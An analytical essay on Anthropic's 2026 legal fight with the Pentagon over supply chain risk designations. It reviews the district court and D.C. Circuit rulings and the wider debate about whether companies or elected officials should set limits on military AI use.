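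*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) reports that suppliers must bring Section 4713 cases directly to the D.C. Circuit, by filing a petition within 60 days of the notice. Anthropic therefore could not bring its whole case before one judge.

### Emil Michael's memorandum

Hegseth based the Section 3252 label on a memorandum in which Michael argued that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law. Michael argued that this met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

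He then said the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when, in his account, the company asked for an approval role in operations. He said it rose further when Anthropic used the negotiations for public relations and became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and finally when its leaders questioned the use of Claude during a military operation.

Nothing on this list is sabotage or evidence that anyone was planning it. Michael's argument also depends on the claim that a supplier with strong views might secretly act on them. That can happen, since people who betray an organisation often have a grievance against it. But many suppliers have a grievance after a hard negotiation, and Michael gave no reason to think Anthropic was more likely than others to act on one. He also listed press statements among the reasons for a penalty, which gave Anthropic some of its best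 evidence that the government was punishing it for speech.

### The March injunction

On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. She suspended Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's order to contractors and the Section 3252 label, which restored the situation before the announcements of 27 February. Under the injunction, the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers by lawful means.

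By early April the administration had removed the labels and cleared the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to a court filing described in AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. In August it asked Judge Lin to delay her final order by a week. She refused, noting that the government had complied with the injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

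### The August judgment on free speech

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have taken the same action without the speech, not merely that it could have.

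The government argued that statements connected with a contract negotiation were not protected speech. Judge Lin disagreed because Amodei was publicly discussing how far the government should use advanced AI, a question that concerns everyone. The Supreme Court had recognised in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018) that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public importance.

She inferred the government's motive mainly from what officials had written. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance", "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology". In his memorandum, Michael complained that the company had chosen to "publicly spat" with the Pentagon. The sanctions also came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Officials announced them on social media before beginning the formal process, which she thought made little sense except as a way to make an example of the company.

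Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk even if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. They noted that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that the sanctions came only after it refused to drop its restrictions. Judge Lin found little in the record to support this argument. Anthropic had worked under the same restrictions for two years while the Pentagon praised it and cleared it for classified work, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press.

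The government also has more freedom to respond to speech as an employer or customer than when it governs. A city might lawfully drop a contractor whose public statements disrupt the work, but it could not fine a resident for saying the same thing. Judge Lin held that the more lenient test for employers and customers did not apply, because Hegseth had forbidden private companies to deal with each other, which no customer can do. She added that Anthropic would win even under that test, because the sanctions went far beyond what the risk of a poisoned model could justify.

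At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he would not answer yes or no.

### Due process, the statute and the stated reasons

Judge Lin also held that the government should have told Anthropic what it was accused of and let it respond before imposing the sanctions. A company has this right when the government both damages its reputation and takes away a legal benefit, which here was the chance to compete for federal work. She relied on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. In that case, the Pentagon had listed a company as a "Chinese military company" without giving it a proper chance to object.

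The government can act before giving notice in an emergency, for instance if a terrorist group might move its money, but it had shown no emergency here. It also could not claim a need for secrecy, because it had filed its entire record on the public docket. With advance notice, Anthropic could have addressed the main fear in Michael's memorandum by explaining that it has no means of switching off a deployed model.

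Judge Lin ruled that Congress wrote the definition in Section 3252 to target covert acts, "not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She reasoned that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly, because otherwise the secretary could use the label on anyone he found hard to trust.

Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. His six identical letters to congressional committees left out the explanation that the statute requires. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, yet Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. He explained that reorganisations had made his office responsible for AI risk assessments, but he did not say that the Pentagon had changed the regulation.

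Finally, Judge Lin found the decision arbitrary, which in law includes giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence or hides the real reason. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court let officials reach a decision they had favoured from the start. However, the officials in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering. The only supporting document that predated Hegseth's announcement was a vendor's background report of 26 February, which contained no evidence of the risks Michael described. Michael's "very close" email to Amodei was further evidence of a pretext.

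These grounds are largely independent. If a higher court decided that Hegseth was not retaliating, it could still overturn the Section 3252 label because he failed to consider less intrusive measures. Trump's order to the agencies is more likely to survive an appeal, because Judge Lin ruled against it only on constitutional grounds.

### The claim Anthropic lost

Anthropic also argued that the president, whatever his motive, had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin rejected this argument because the company had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing, and because the Supreme Court has held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Her judgment therefore leaves open whether a president could order agencies to drop a supplier for a legitimate reason and after a fair process.

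Like the injunction, the judgment leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic under the ordinary rules, as long as it does not retaliate. The judgment does not cover the Section 4713 label.

### The D.C. Circuit's refusal of a stay

On 11 March Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Section 4713 label while the case proceeded. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April. Such a decision depends partly on who would suffer more from waiting for a final ruling. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. They did not rule on whether the label was lawful, and they agreed to hear the case quickly.

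Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Katsas and Rao questioned at the 19 May argument whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth. Two days later, the judges asked for more briefs, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By 4 June the Pentagon had reconsidered its determination and sent Anthropic the result, which evidently left the label in place. Anthropic filed a second petition, which the court combined with the first.

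### The ruling of 25 September

Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. They found "ample support" for the label. They noted that Anthropic itself says it encodes restrictions into Claude that prevent it from doing certain tasks. From this they concluded that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

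The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but it held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, if Anthropic trained the next Claude Gov to refuse to summarise intercepted phone calls, that training could count as manipulation whether the company wanted to protect privacy or to help a foreign government.

The court then largely left Hegseth to weigh the risks. According to Military Times, Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could shut down a deployed model, so the realistic danger is an unexpected refusal.

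The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint about notice. Section 4713 lets an agency head who finds an urgent national-security need act at once and complete the normal steps later. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) describes the ruling as upholding an immediate blacklisting on urgent national-security grounds. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it received the Pentagon's notice on 4 March but did not receive the determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

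The urgency is open to doubt, since the Pentagon had used Claude Gov for about a year before Hegseth signed and kept using it for months afterwards. But the war with Iran had begun three days before he signed, and judges are reluctant to dispute a defense secretary's view of what is urgent in wartime. Winning only on the notice argument might not have helped Anthropic much. In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had made a procedural error but left Hesai's label in place while the department reconsidered.

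### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson, a George H. W. Bush nominee, disagreed with the majority about what Section 4713 covers. She wrote that the section does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk that justifies blacklisting. The quotation comes from ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), which the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva appears to have republished.

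The statute's wording somewhat supports her position. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions. Courts often interpret a general term at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and a restriction the seller discloses before the sale has little in common with sabotage.

The majority's reading has textual support too. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list. It also chose "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018, although it could have copied the narrower wording of Section 3252. A hidden refusal can harm a military unit even if the engineer who trained the model meant well.

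Henderson's point about openness is more persuasive for contract terms, such as the two restrictions in dispute, than for trained behaviour. The Pentagon can read a term before it signs, but it can discover a model's refusals only by testing.

### Why both rulings can stand

In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a commentary favourable to the Pentagon, Eastman (2026) says the ruling confirms that the department need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. But Judge Lin had also accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The courts disagreed about whether it could also formally exclude Anthropic as a security risk.

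The different wording of the statutes explains much of the result on that question. By building limits into its product, a company can meet the D.C. Circuit majority's definition of manipulation without being an adversary that might subvert a military system. The majority therefore said it had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions and explained that Section 4713 requires no "bad motive" on Anthropic's part, according to ETV Bharat.

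The courts also reviewed different actions. Only Judge Lin reviewed Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which were much broader than either label. The D.C. Circuit's ruling did not restore them, but it allows the Pentagon to remove Claude and to forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.

### Speech or refusal of a contract term

The statutes cannot explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation. Hegseth signed both labels on the same day after the same dispute, so he is very unlikely to have signed one to punish Anthropic's speech and the other for wholly unrelated reasons. The majority's "no quarrel" remark cannot cover Judge Lin's finding on speech, because the majority rejected the same accusation of retaliation.

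Anthropic's refusal to sign the "all lawful uses" clause was almost certainly one cause of the label. Hegseth would probably not have imposed the label if Anthropic had signed on 27 February, even without withdrawing any of its criticism, because his ultimatum offered those terms. The D.C. Circuit had already called the refusal the "impetus" for the label in its April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

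But a penalty can have more than one cause, and courts deciding a retaliation claim consider what the government would have done if Anthropic had refused quietly. The timing gives both sides some support. Hegseth threatened the label on 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused, which suggests that he cared about the clause. By then, though, Amodei had published his essay on AI surveillance and weapons and discussed the subject with the New York Times, and newspapers had covered the dispute for weeks.

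Anthropic would very likely have lost its Pentagon work even if it had refused quietly. It seems much less likely that the president would then have attacked the company online and ordered every civilian agency to drop it. The evidence of retaliation is therefore strongest for the wider bans, which the D.C. Circuit did not have to judge. The evidence is more mixed for the formal labels, though Michael's complaints about the press still count against the government.

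### How the majority's rule would treat an ordinary licence

Suppose a company sells the Pentagon a mapping program with a licence for 500 users. The limit is on the first page of the licence, and the program rejects the 501st person who tries to log in. During a crisis, a headquarters needs 600 people to use it.

On the majority's reading of "manipulate", an ordinary software company could be a supply chain risk if it designed a limit into its product to sell more licences. The company is a "person", its motive does not matter, and the limit denies soldiers the use of the program.

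The majority might reply that it was concerned with work the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized", and that no reasonable official could think the licence covered 600 people. That reply would protect the mapping company if the contract determines what is authorised, but much less if the Pentagon's own opinion does, as "deems" suggests. Anthropic's existing terms did not authorise the two restricted uses either, which is why the Pentagon wanted new terms.

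If the limit exists only on paper and the program lets everyone in, the company has not manipulated anything, but it could add a lock to the next version. The majority accepted a reasonable fear of future manipulation in Anthropic's case, and almost every software supplier can change its next version.

Such a company is better protected by the rule that the government may exclude a supplier only if exclusion is necessary and no milder measure will do. Here, the Pentagon could buy another 100 licences instead. How much the rule protects a supplier depends on how closely judges examine the government's claim that exclusion meets this test, and the majority largely trusted Hegseth's claim. Under Henderson's reading, the company would not need the rule, because it enforced its limit openly.

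The majority's definition appears to cover more than unpredictable refusals by AI models. A defender of the ruling could say that AI is different because a model may refuse a request that neither side expected, while everyone knows in advance what a 500-user limit will do. That difference is a good reason for a special rule, but only for unpredictable refusals.

### Outside briefs

Most of the outside groups that filed briefs in Washington supported Anthropic, though the number of briefs is little evidence of who is right on the law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket lists 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, civil-liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity.

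The technology industry's trade associations also supported Anthropic, and their support is more telling because they represent companies that could take over its government work. In a brief quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and contractors unsure which rules applied to products that Claude had helped to build. They also feared that the government could do the same to their members without findings or a fair process.

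As of late August, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed the only brief supporting the government on the Washington docket. His *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It objects that Judge Lin's judgment gives too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when the supplier of a critical AI system "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a sound reason to choose a different supplier, but it does not show that the supplier is an adversary, which Section 3252 requires.

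### The rehearing request and the Ninth Circuit

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Those cases show that the full court is willing to correct such rulings, but appeals courts deny most requests for a full-court rehearing.

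If the court grants a rehearing, it will usually set aside the panel's judgment. But the Pentagon's label would remain in force unless the judges also suspended it, which the panel refused to do in April.

The government appealed the March injunction in the California case to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The appeal now matters less because Judge Lin's final judgment in August replaced the temporary injunction. It is unclear whether the government has appealed that judgment.

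In such an appeal, the government could cite the D.C. Circuit's rejection of the retaliation claim, although that ruling does not bind the Ninth Circuit. Anthropic would benefit from a record in which the government left most of the company's evidence unanswered. If the two appeals courts disagreed about whether the government had retaliated, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to take the case.

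## The arguments over who should decide

The courts ruled on what two procurement statutes allow, but not on who should set the limits on military AI. In public debate on that question, people often fail to distinguish between a company refusing to sell its product for some use, a government refusing to buy on the company's terms, and a government punishing the company or forcing it to supply the product.

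People on opposite sides often agree that either party may refuse to do business with the other. Thayer, whose institute backed the government in court, accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports Anthropic, writes in *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the Pentagon may sign or reject any contract it likes. A court brief excerpted by the Society for the Rule of Law, a legal group critical of the designation, defends both the company's right to configure its product and the Pentagon's right to refuse it.

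Believing that elected leaders should run wars is not enough to justify blacklisting a supplier. Someone can think the Pentagon was right to reject Anthropic's terms and still think the blacklisting was wrong.

### Democratic accountability

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, argues that voters must control the military through the people they elect. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him warning that the alternative is a "corporatocracy", in which executives control foreign policy. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but not an executive such as Dario Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made a similar point in April, writing that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'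 in Iran conflict*.

This principle should appeal to Anthropic's supporters too, because a rule about who decides has to be acceptable even to people who oppose the executive's politics. Suppose the owner of a satellite network disliked one of America's allies and barred the Pentagon from using the network to defend it. Many people who admire Amodei's restrictions would be appalled, even if the ban had been in the contract from the start.

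Amodei wrote in his February statement that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. If a president orders an attack with autonomous drones, Anthropic's restriction means that Claude cannot run them, but the order remains in force. Similarly, the satellite owner's ban would not stop the Pentagon from defending the ally if it had another network. How much power a refusal gives an executive depends largely on whether the government has an alternative.

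Luckey also thinks the government should decide whom a defence company sells to. Governments forbid many sales, for instance through export controls, but they rarely require companies to sell. Luckey told the New York Post that Google's withdrawal from Project Maven pointed to a world in which Silicon Valley executives had more power over foreign policy than the president. But the president still had Project Maven after Google withdrew, because other companies did the work.

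Dean Ball, who worked in the Trump administration in 2025, warns in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* against equating democratic control with government control. An election every four years gives officials little information about what voters think of a classified programme they have never heard of. Between elections, accountability depends on Congress, inspectors and courts finding out what agencies do. Gruber (2026), a technology writer who shares Luckey's fear of corporatocracy, complained that Congress was missing from the dispute.

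The accountability argument therefore depends on whether oversight works. If Congress and the courts can see and correct what agencies do with AI, a supplier's restriction takes a choice away from accountable people for little benefit. If they cannot, voters do not really control the choice under an "any lawful use" clause either. Amodei is still not accountable to the public, which has no way to appeal if he sets a limit in the wrong place. Weak oversight is a reason to tolerate a private restriction for a while, but a poor reason to rely on it permanently.

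### When the law is out of date

Amodei's argument about surveillance fits that temporary role. He told the Pentagon by email that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In one reply, Emil Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of all lawful uses. That requires a lot of trust, because an agency may be able to profile a whole city without breaking the law.

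Some of Anthropic's critics share much of its concern about surveillance. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, writes in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that many supposed safeguards against surveillance were only the effort it required, which AI removes. He wishes that telephone companies had taken a stand like Anthropic's against the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. But he wants new laws and stronger oversight to address the problem, and thinks that letting an unelected executive decide leads to an "even more despotic future".

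Ball also considers legislation the proper route, but he calls the idea of passing a law "increasingly a joke" in America today. People who want a result within a few years therefore use whatever other means they have, which in Anthropic's case was a contract. Alexander argues that if Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's clause and later received an illegal request, the request would probably be so secret that the company could not even mention it, which would make it hard to challenge in court.

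The government can reply that every company thinks some law is out of date. A bank may consider the reporting rules obsolete, but it still has to file its reports. The comparison is imperfect, because a bank that stopped filing would break the law, whereas no law requires Anthropic to analyse Americans' phone records. Anthropic only has to explain a legal refusal, which is much easier than justifying breaking the law.

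Amodei's argument that the law is outdated supports a restriction only until Congress has considered what AI can do, but Anthropic's restriction had no such end point. A ban that lapsed when Congress legislated would have fit his reasoning better and been easier to defend against Luckey.

If Congress had authorised mass surveillance, Anthropic could still have refused on grounds of conscience. The company told the court that removing the limits it considers essential would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That may justify Anthropic's refusal to sell, but it doesn't give others a reason to think the law would be wrong.

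### Relying on a supplier during an operation

A commander may care more about whether the software will work when needed than about political theory. Thayer's institute, the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. O'Neill (2026) adds in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that a company cannot market itself as indispensable to the country's defence and then claim the right to decide when the country may use its product.

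An officer may have to interpret a restriction in the middle of a crisis, even if negotiators agreed on it years earlier. Suppose war breaks out around a foreign city where thousands of Americans live, and an officer wants Claude to search purchased phone-location records to find them all so that helicopters can rescue them. The search would track Americans in bulk without suspicion, so a lawyer might wonder whether the contract forbids it. Luckey had this sort of difficulty in mind when he asked on X what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive", and whether a carrier group parked off a hostile coast is defending itself.

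Anthropic responds that it sets general terms and does not judge individual operations. Amodei wrote in February that the company had never objected to a particular military operation or tried to limit its technology's use "in an ad hoc manner". A veto would let Anthropic review each plan and block those it disliked, whereas planners know a contract term in advance and can choose another tool.

The design of Claude Gov supports Anthropic on this point. The company could neither see the rescue search nor stop it, so the officer would decide, and any argument would come afterwards, when Anthropic might allege a breach or decline to supply the next model. Hegseth's claim that the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military greatly overstates what the restriction could do. A supplier that runs its own classifier on a model in its own data centre, as OpenAI says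 it does, is much better placed to interrupt an operation.

The evidence about Anthropic's past conduct is less clear. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court relied partly on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. This evidence is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement, unless the company was explaining its terms without objecting to the operation. Judge Lin found no evidence in the California record that Anthropic had tried to stop any use of Claude.

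Thayer makes a narrower version of the reliance argument, saying that a company cannot reasonably expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". But the Pentagon knew the terms when it let Claude into those systems. Ball notes that Trump's officials had a chance to review the two restrictions when they expanded the arrangement in July 2025, and accepted them. Alexander also argues that the Pentagon was the one trying to change the deal.

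Still, a department that finds it depends on a supplier far more than it expected has a fair reason to ask for new terms or to leave, and Amodei had offered to help with the move. It also has reason to want a promise that the supplier will not cut off its product during an operation and will give long notice before ending support. Such a promise would have addressed much of the worry about reliance without allowing either of the restricted uses.

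### What other arms makers decide

Luckey sees no reason to treat AI developers differently from missile makers, which do not choose their missiles' targets. He wrote that the same problems arise with any ethically difficult capability.

Ball replies that military contracts are full of limits set by sellers. A telecommunications company may forbid the use of its system in certain countries, which he says is common with products like Elon Musk's Starlink. A fighter jet's maker may certify it only for certain conditions and withdraw the warranty if the air force exceeds them.

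Ball nevertheless sees an important difference between technical limits and policy limits. A jet manufacturer states a technical limit when it says its jet is not certified above a certain altitude, and sets a policy limit when it tells the air force that pilots may not fly above that altitude. He thinks the military probably should not accept policy limits and companies should not try to set them. But he adds that no law forbids them, partly because the line between the two kinds of limit is so hard to draw.

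Amodei's main reason for restricting Claude's use in autonomous weapons was technical, but Anthropic wrote the restriction as a ban. It could instead have declared that Claude is not certified to select targets, refused liability for the results and left the choice to the Pentagon. That would have answered Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic was claiming a veto.

Amodei wanted more than a warning because, he said, Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangers "America's warfighters and civilians". The Pentagon can accept a risk on behalf of its own soldiers, as it does when it has them fly an experimental aircraft. But a family living next door to a target has not agreed to the risk, and a waiver between Anthropic and the Pentagon would not protect them. The law of war is supposed to protect them, so the argument again depends on how well officials follow and enforce the law.

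A company that makes a general-purpose model also has fewer choices about what to sell than a weapons maker does. An aircraft manufacturer that objects to bombing can build cargo planes. Anthropic sells one model that can summarise a supply report or pick a target, so a usage policy is the simplest way to sell the first service without the second. Truck makers also sell general-purpose products and do not usually restrict how armies use them, but a truck does not choose its destination, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep its model from choosing targets.

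### What the maker knows about its product

Amodei based his proposals to Michael on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave. A developer sees its models fail throughout training and testing and may recognise a weakness sooner than a military evaluator would, so a buyer that ignores such advice is taking an avoidable risk.

But a developer's knowledge of where its product fails is a better reason to warn the military than to forbid a use. An engineer may tell an officer that a bridge can safely carry 40 tonnes, and the officer may still send a 45-tonne tank across it if the crew will otherwise be captured. The officer is better placed than the engineer to judge the danger of waiting, and Anthropic is even further from the battlefield than that engineer.

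The two sides could have settled part of this dispute by agreeing on a realistic test and an acceptable error rate, and lifting the weapons restriction when a model passed.

Technical knowledge gives Anthropic much less authority over surveillance. Whether the government should profile its own citizens at all is a political question that testing a model cannot settle.

### The freedom to refuse

Alexander regards Anthropic's refusal as an ordinary use of freedom of contract and freedom of conscience. He thinks citizens owe the military what the law requires and have no further duty to violate their consciences. Ball appeals to private property. He imagines the military offering to buy Google's search data on individuals worldwide, to use however it wants, and threatening Google with a supply chain designation if it objects. He sees no difference in principle between that threat and the one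 against Anthropic.

Companies also sometimes refuse to let governments use their products for lawful non-military purposes. In 2016 the drug maker Pfizer tightened its controls to stop American states from using its products in executions. Elected officials in those states had chosen to keep the death penalty, but Pfizer did not have to help them carry it out, and the states could look for other suppliers or methods.

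This freedom is most open to challenge when the buyer has no other supplier. Alexander concedes that Anthropic's refusal might be a national-security matter if there were no other AI companies. Since there are others, he thinks the Pentagon should have accepted the annoyance of connecting a rival's model to its classified systems.

In February 2026 he was only partly right, because replacing Claude took the Pentagon more than six months. The argument from reliance was therefore strongest when the dispute began, and it weakened with each new supplier the Pentagon approved.

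Because there are other suppliers, Anthropic's defenders also cannot fully rely on both of their claims, that a refusal leaves the government free to act and that it protects the public. A refusal protects the public less if the government can turn to another developer. If every capable developer refused, the public would be safer, but a handful of executives would have blocked a use that elected officials wanted. By May, the first claim fitted the facts much better than the second.

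A company may reasonably refuse even when its refusal changes nothing. Some people refuse to work in a slaughterhouse even though they know someone else will take the job. This reasoning supports Anthropic's choice about its own conduct, but it doesn't entitle the company to set policy for the country.

### If AI is as dangerous as a weapon

Thompson makes a harsher argument than Luckey's, and says it has nothing to do with belief in democracy. In January, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes the comparison literally and argues that if a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy that company. On this view, a company that controls AI looks more like a rival to the state as AI becomes more powerful.

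Thompson concludes that unless Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about its models to Congress and the president, the government will either destroy the company or remove Amodei. He says he does not want Anthropic destroyed, and he admits that current models do not yet rival the US military. He is mainly predicting what a powerful state will tolerate. The journalist Nilay Patel nevertheless called the column a "full-throated case for fascism". Gruber quotes him but read it as a case against corporatocracy.

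Foretek (2026) reports that in November a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI when it urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case.

Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who defends Anthropic's decision, points out that Thompson takes a claim about international law and applies it within the United States. Thompson believes that "might makes right" between countries because nobody can enforce international law against a powerful state. But US courts can enforce the law against the government. The administration complied with Judge Lin's injunction, for example. A government that obeys court orders has options besides destroying a company or submitting to it.

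The comparison with nuclear weapons also supports a different policy from the one Hegseth chose. When Congress decided in 1946 that atomic energy was too dangerous to leave in private hands, it passed a law putting the technology under a civilian commission. The supply chain designation gave the government no such control over Claude. It pushed Claude out of the military but left Anthropic free to build stronger models and sell them to almost everyone else.

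Amodei's warnings give the public a reason to expect more state control of AI, but no particular reason to remove two safety restrictions from a contract. A developer that believes its product is dangerous would be inconsistent if it sold that product without any limits.

Thompson also argues that the United States must develop autonomous weapons because its adversaries certainly will. This argument has some force for weapons but almost none for domestic surveillance, because compiling a file on every American would not make the United States safer, even if China compiled one on every Chinese citizen.

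Competition with China is also an argument against the blacklisting. Seventeen former national-security officials told the D.C. Circuit in October that the designation could cut the government off from advanced AI, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos.

### Punishing the company or forcing it to supply

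Luckey supported the blacklisting and would have gone further, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). Few other commentators who reject a private veto agreed. Thompson called Hegseth's announcement an extreme measure and reported "near universal dismay", even among people who sympathised with the Pentagon's principle.

The best reason for doing more than cancelling Anthropic's contract is that other contractors' products may contain Claude. If a company sold the Pentagon an intelligence tool that included Claude, Anthropic's usage policy would apply to the tool, so the Pentagon could end its own agreement with Anthropic and still face the same restrictions. Government lawyers told Judge Lin that ordinary purchasing powers would not adequately address this risk. She noted that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned it.

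Ball takes the problem seriously but proposes a milder solution. The Pentagon could advise its contractors not to accept policy limits from their own suppliers. For classified AI work, it could also add a clause to its purchasing rules that requires suppliers to waive such limits within a set time. Anthropic would have lost that business if it had still refused, but the rule would have applied to every developer, and the Pentagon would not have had to call any of them a security threat. Hegseth had already ordered a standard "any lawful use" clause in January, so he could have waited a few months for a rule of this kind.

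The former officials, who include Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, argue that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. Anthropic made a similar argument in its own request for a rehearing, saying that American businesses now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Hegseth first tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic at all, which weakens the possible defense that the designation covers only military supply chains.

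Alexander would rather the Pentagon openly compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act than use the supply chain label. Using the Act would make the Pentagon look authoritarian, bring it bad publicity and perhaps lead Congress to reconsider the law, which he regards as the system working properly. If a law really did compel Anthropic, he thinks the company should either obey or practise civil disobedience and accept the punishment.

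Compulsion would also fit Luckey's principle better than a blacklist. Elected legislators passed the Defense Production Act, and officials who used it would have to take responsibility for demanding the help. But compulsion would be harsher on Anthropic and its staff in one important way, because they would have to take part in work the company considers wrong, not just lose customers. A democracy might justify that in a desperate war when no other supplier can do the job. The Pentagon was not in that position, since it was signing with Anthropic's competitors the same week.

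### Critics of both sides

Some critics think Anthropic asked for too little. Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology-policy programme at the University of Oxford, notes in *Expert Comment* that neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners. She also worries about harm to civilians from decision-support systems, which Anthropic permits and armies have already used in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran.

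Luckey's approach would give foreigners no say either, since they can't vote in American elections. Even America's allies had little say. Rosen writes that Britain's defence ministry receives Anthropic's models through Palantir, so a decision in Washington could disrupt its work. She also reports that Chinese state-affiliated commentators presented the quarrel as proof that China's closer integration of companies and armed forces is better.

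Ball faults both the developers and the government. He supports limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons and praises the developers for caring about them, but he doubts that they belong in a defence contract. A contractual restriction binds only the parties, who can remove it without asking anyone else. He criticises the government much more severely. He calls Hegseth's threat an attempt at "corporate murder" and says its message to every investor is to do business on the government's terms or lose the business.

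A law professor with a role at the Federal Trade Commission, writing in Fortune (2026), was struck that the usual positions had reversed. Technology companies have for years cited the First Amendment to escape legal accountability, but Anthropic was citing it to keep a safeguard for the public that the government wanted to remove.

Rosen considers the episode a failure of public governance that began before Trump's administration and will outlast it. Companies tried to fill gaps in the law on weapons and surveillance with usage policies, which she calls no substitute for proper public rules. She applies the same criticism to OpenAI's agreement, which the parties negotiated quickly and in private, without oversight from Congress.

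Her diagnosis explains why a win for either side would have settled little. Even if Hegseth had accepted Anthropic's terms in February, Americans' protection from AI surveillance would still have depended partly on a contract that most of them could not read and that the Pentagon could avoid by using another company's model.

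## Limits set by legislation and treaty

Ben Thompson and Dean Ball judge Anthropic very differently, but both would rather have Congress set the limits on military AI. At a Senate hearing in early 2026, Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, said there was "really no law" on the subject and blamed both parties, according to a news report reposted by Newswav. She exaggerated a little, since the law of war and surveillance statutes also apply to AI, but most of those rules are older than today's models.

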